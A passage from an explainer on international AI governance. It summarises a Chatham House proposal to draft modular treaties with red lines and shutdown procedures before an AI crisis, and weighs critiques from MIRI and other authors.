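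Governments can do some of this work before an emergency. The paper recommends drafting treaties in modules, so negotiators can select the parts that fit. Each draft would contain agreed red lines, and crossing one would trigger a procedure, such as reporting an AI-designed biological threat. Safety institutes would need legal authority to act in a crisis, and developers would need tested ways to shut models down. The paper cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a precedent. It added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol, and American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments agreed to it.

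Three crises are too few to show how often disasters lead to agreements, and several aviation disasters did not. The condition of equal harm may also be hard to meet, since an AI failure could easily hurt one power and help its rival. And governments can learn from a crisis only if they survive it. MIRI proposes stopping dangerous systems before anyone trains them because it believes humanity might not survive the first serious failure. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, regard the warnings from technology executives as sufficient reason for urgent legal work.

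A disaster that hurt all the major powers and still produced no agreement, even with drafts ready, would count against the Chatham House proposal. If countries reached a demanding agreement without a disaster, that would count against its diagnosis. Krasodomski (2026) is still seeking such an agreement, and argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its G20 presidency to pursue global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.
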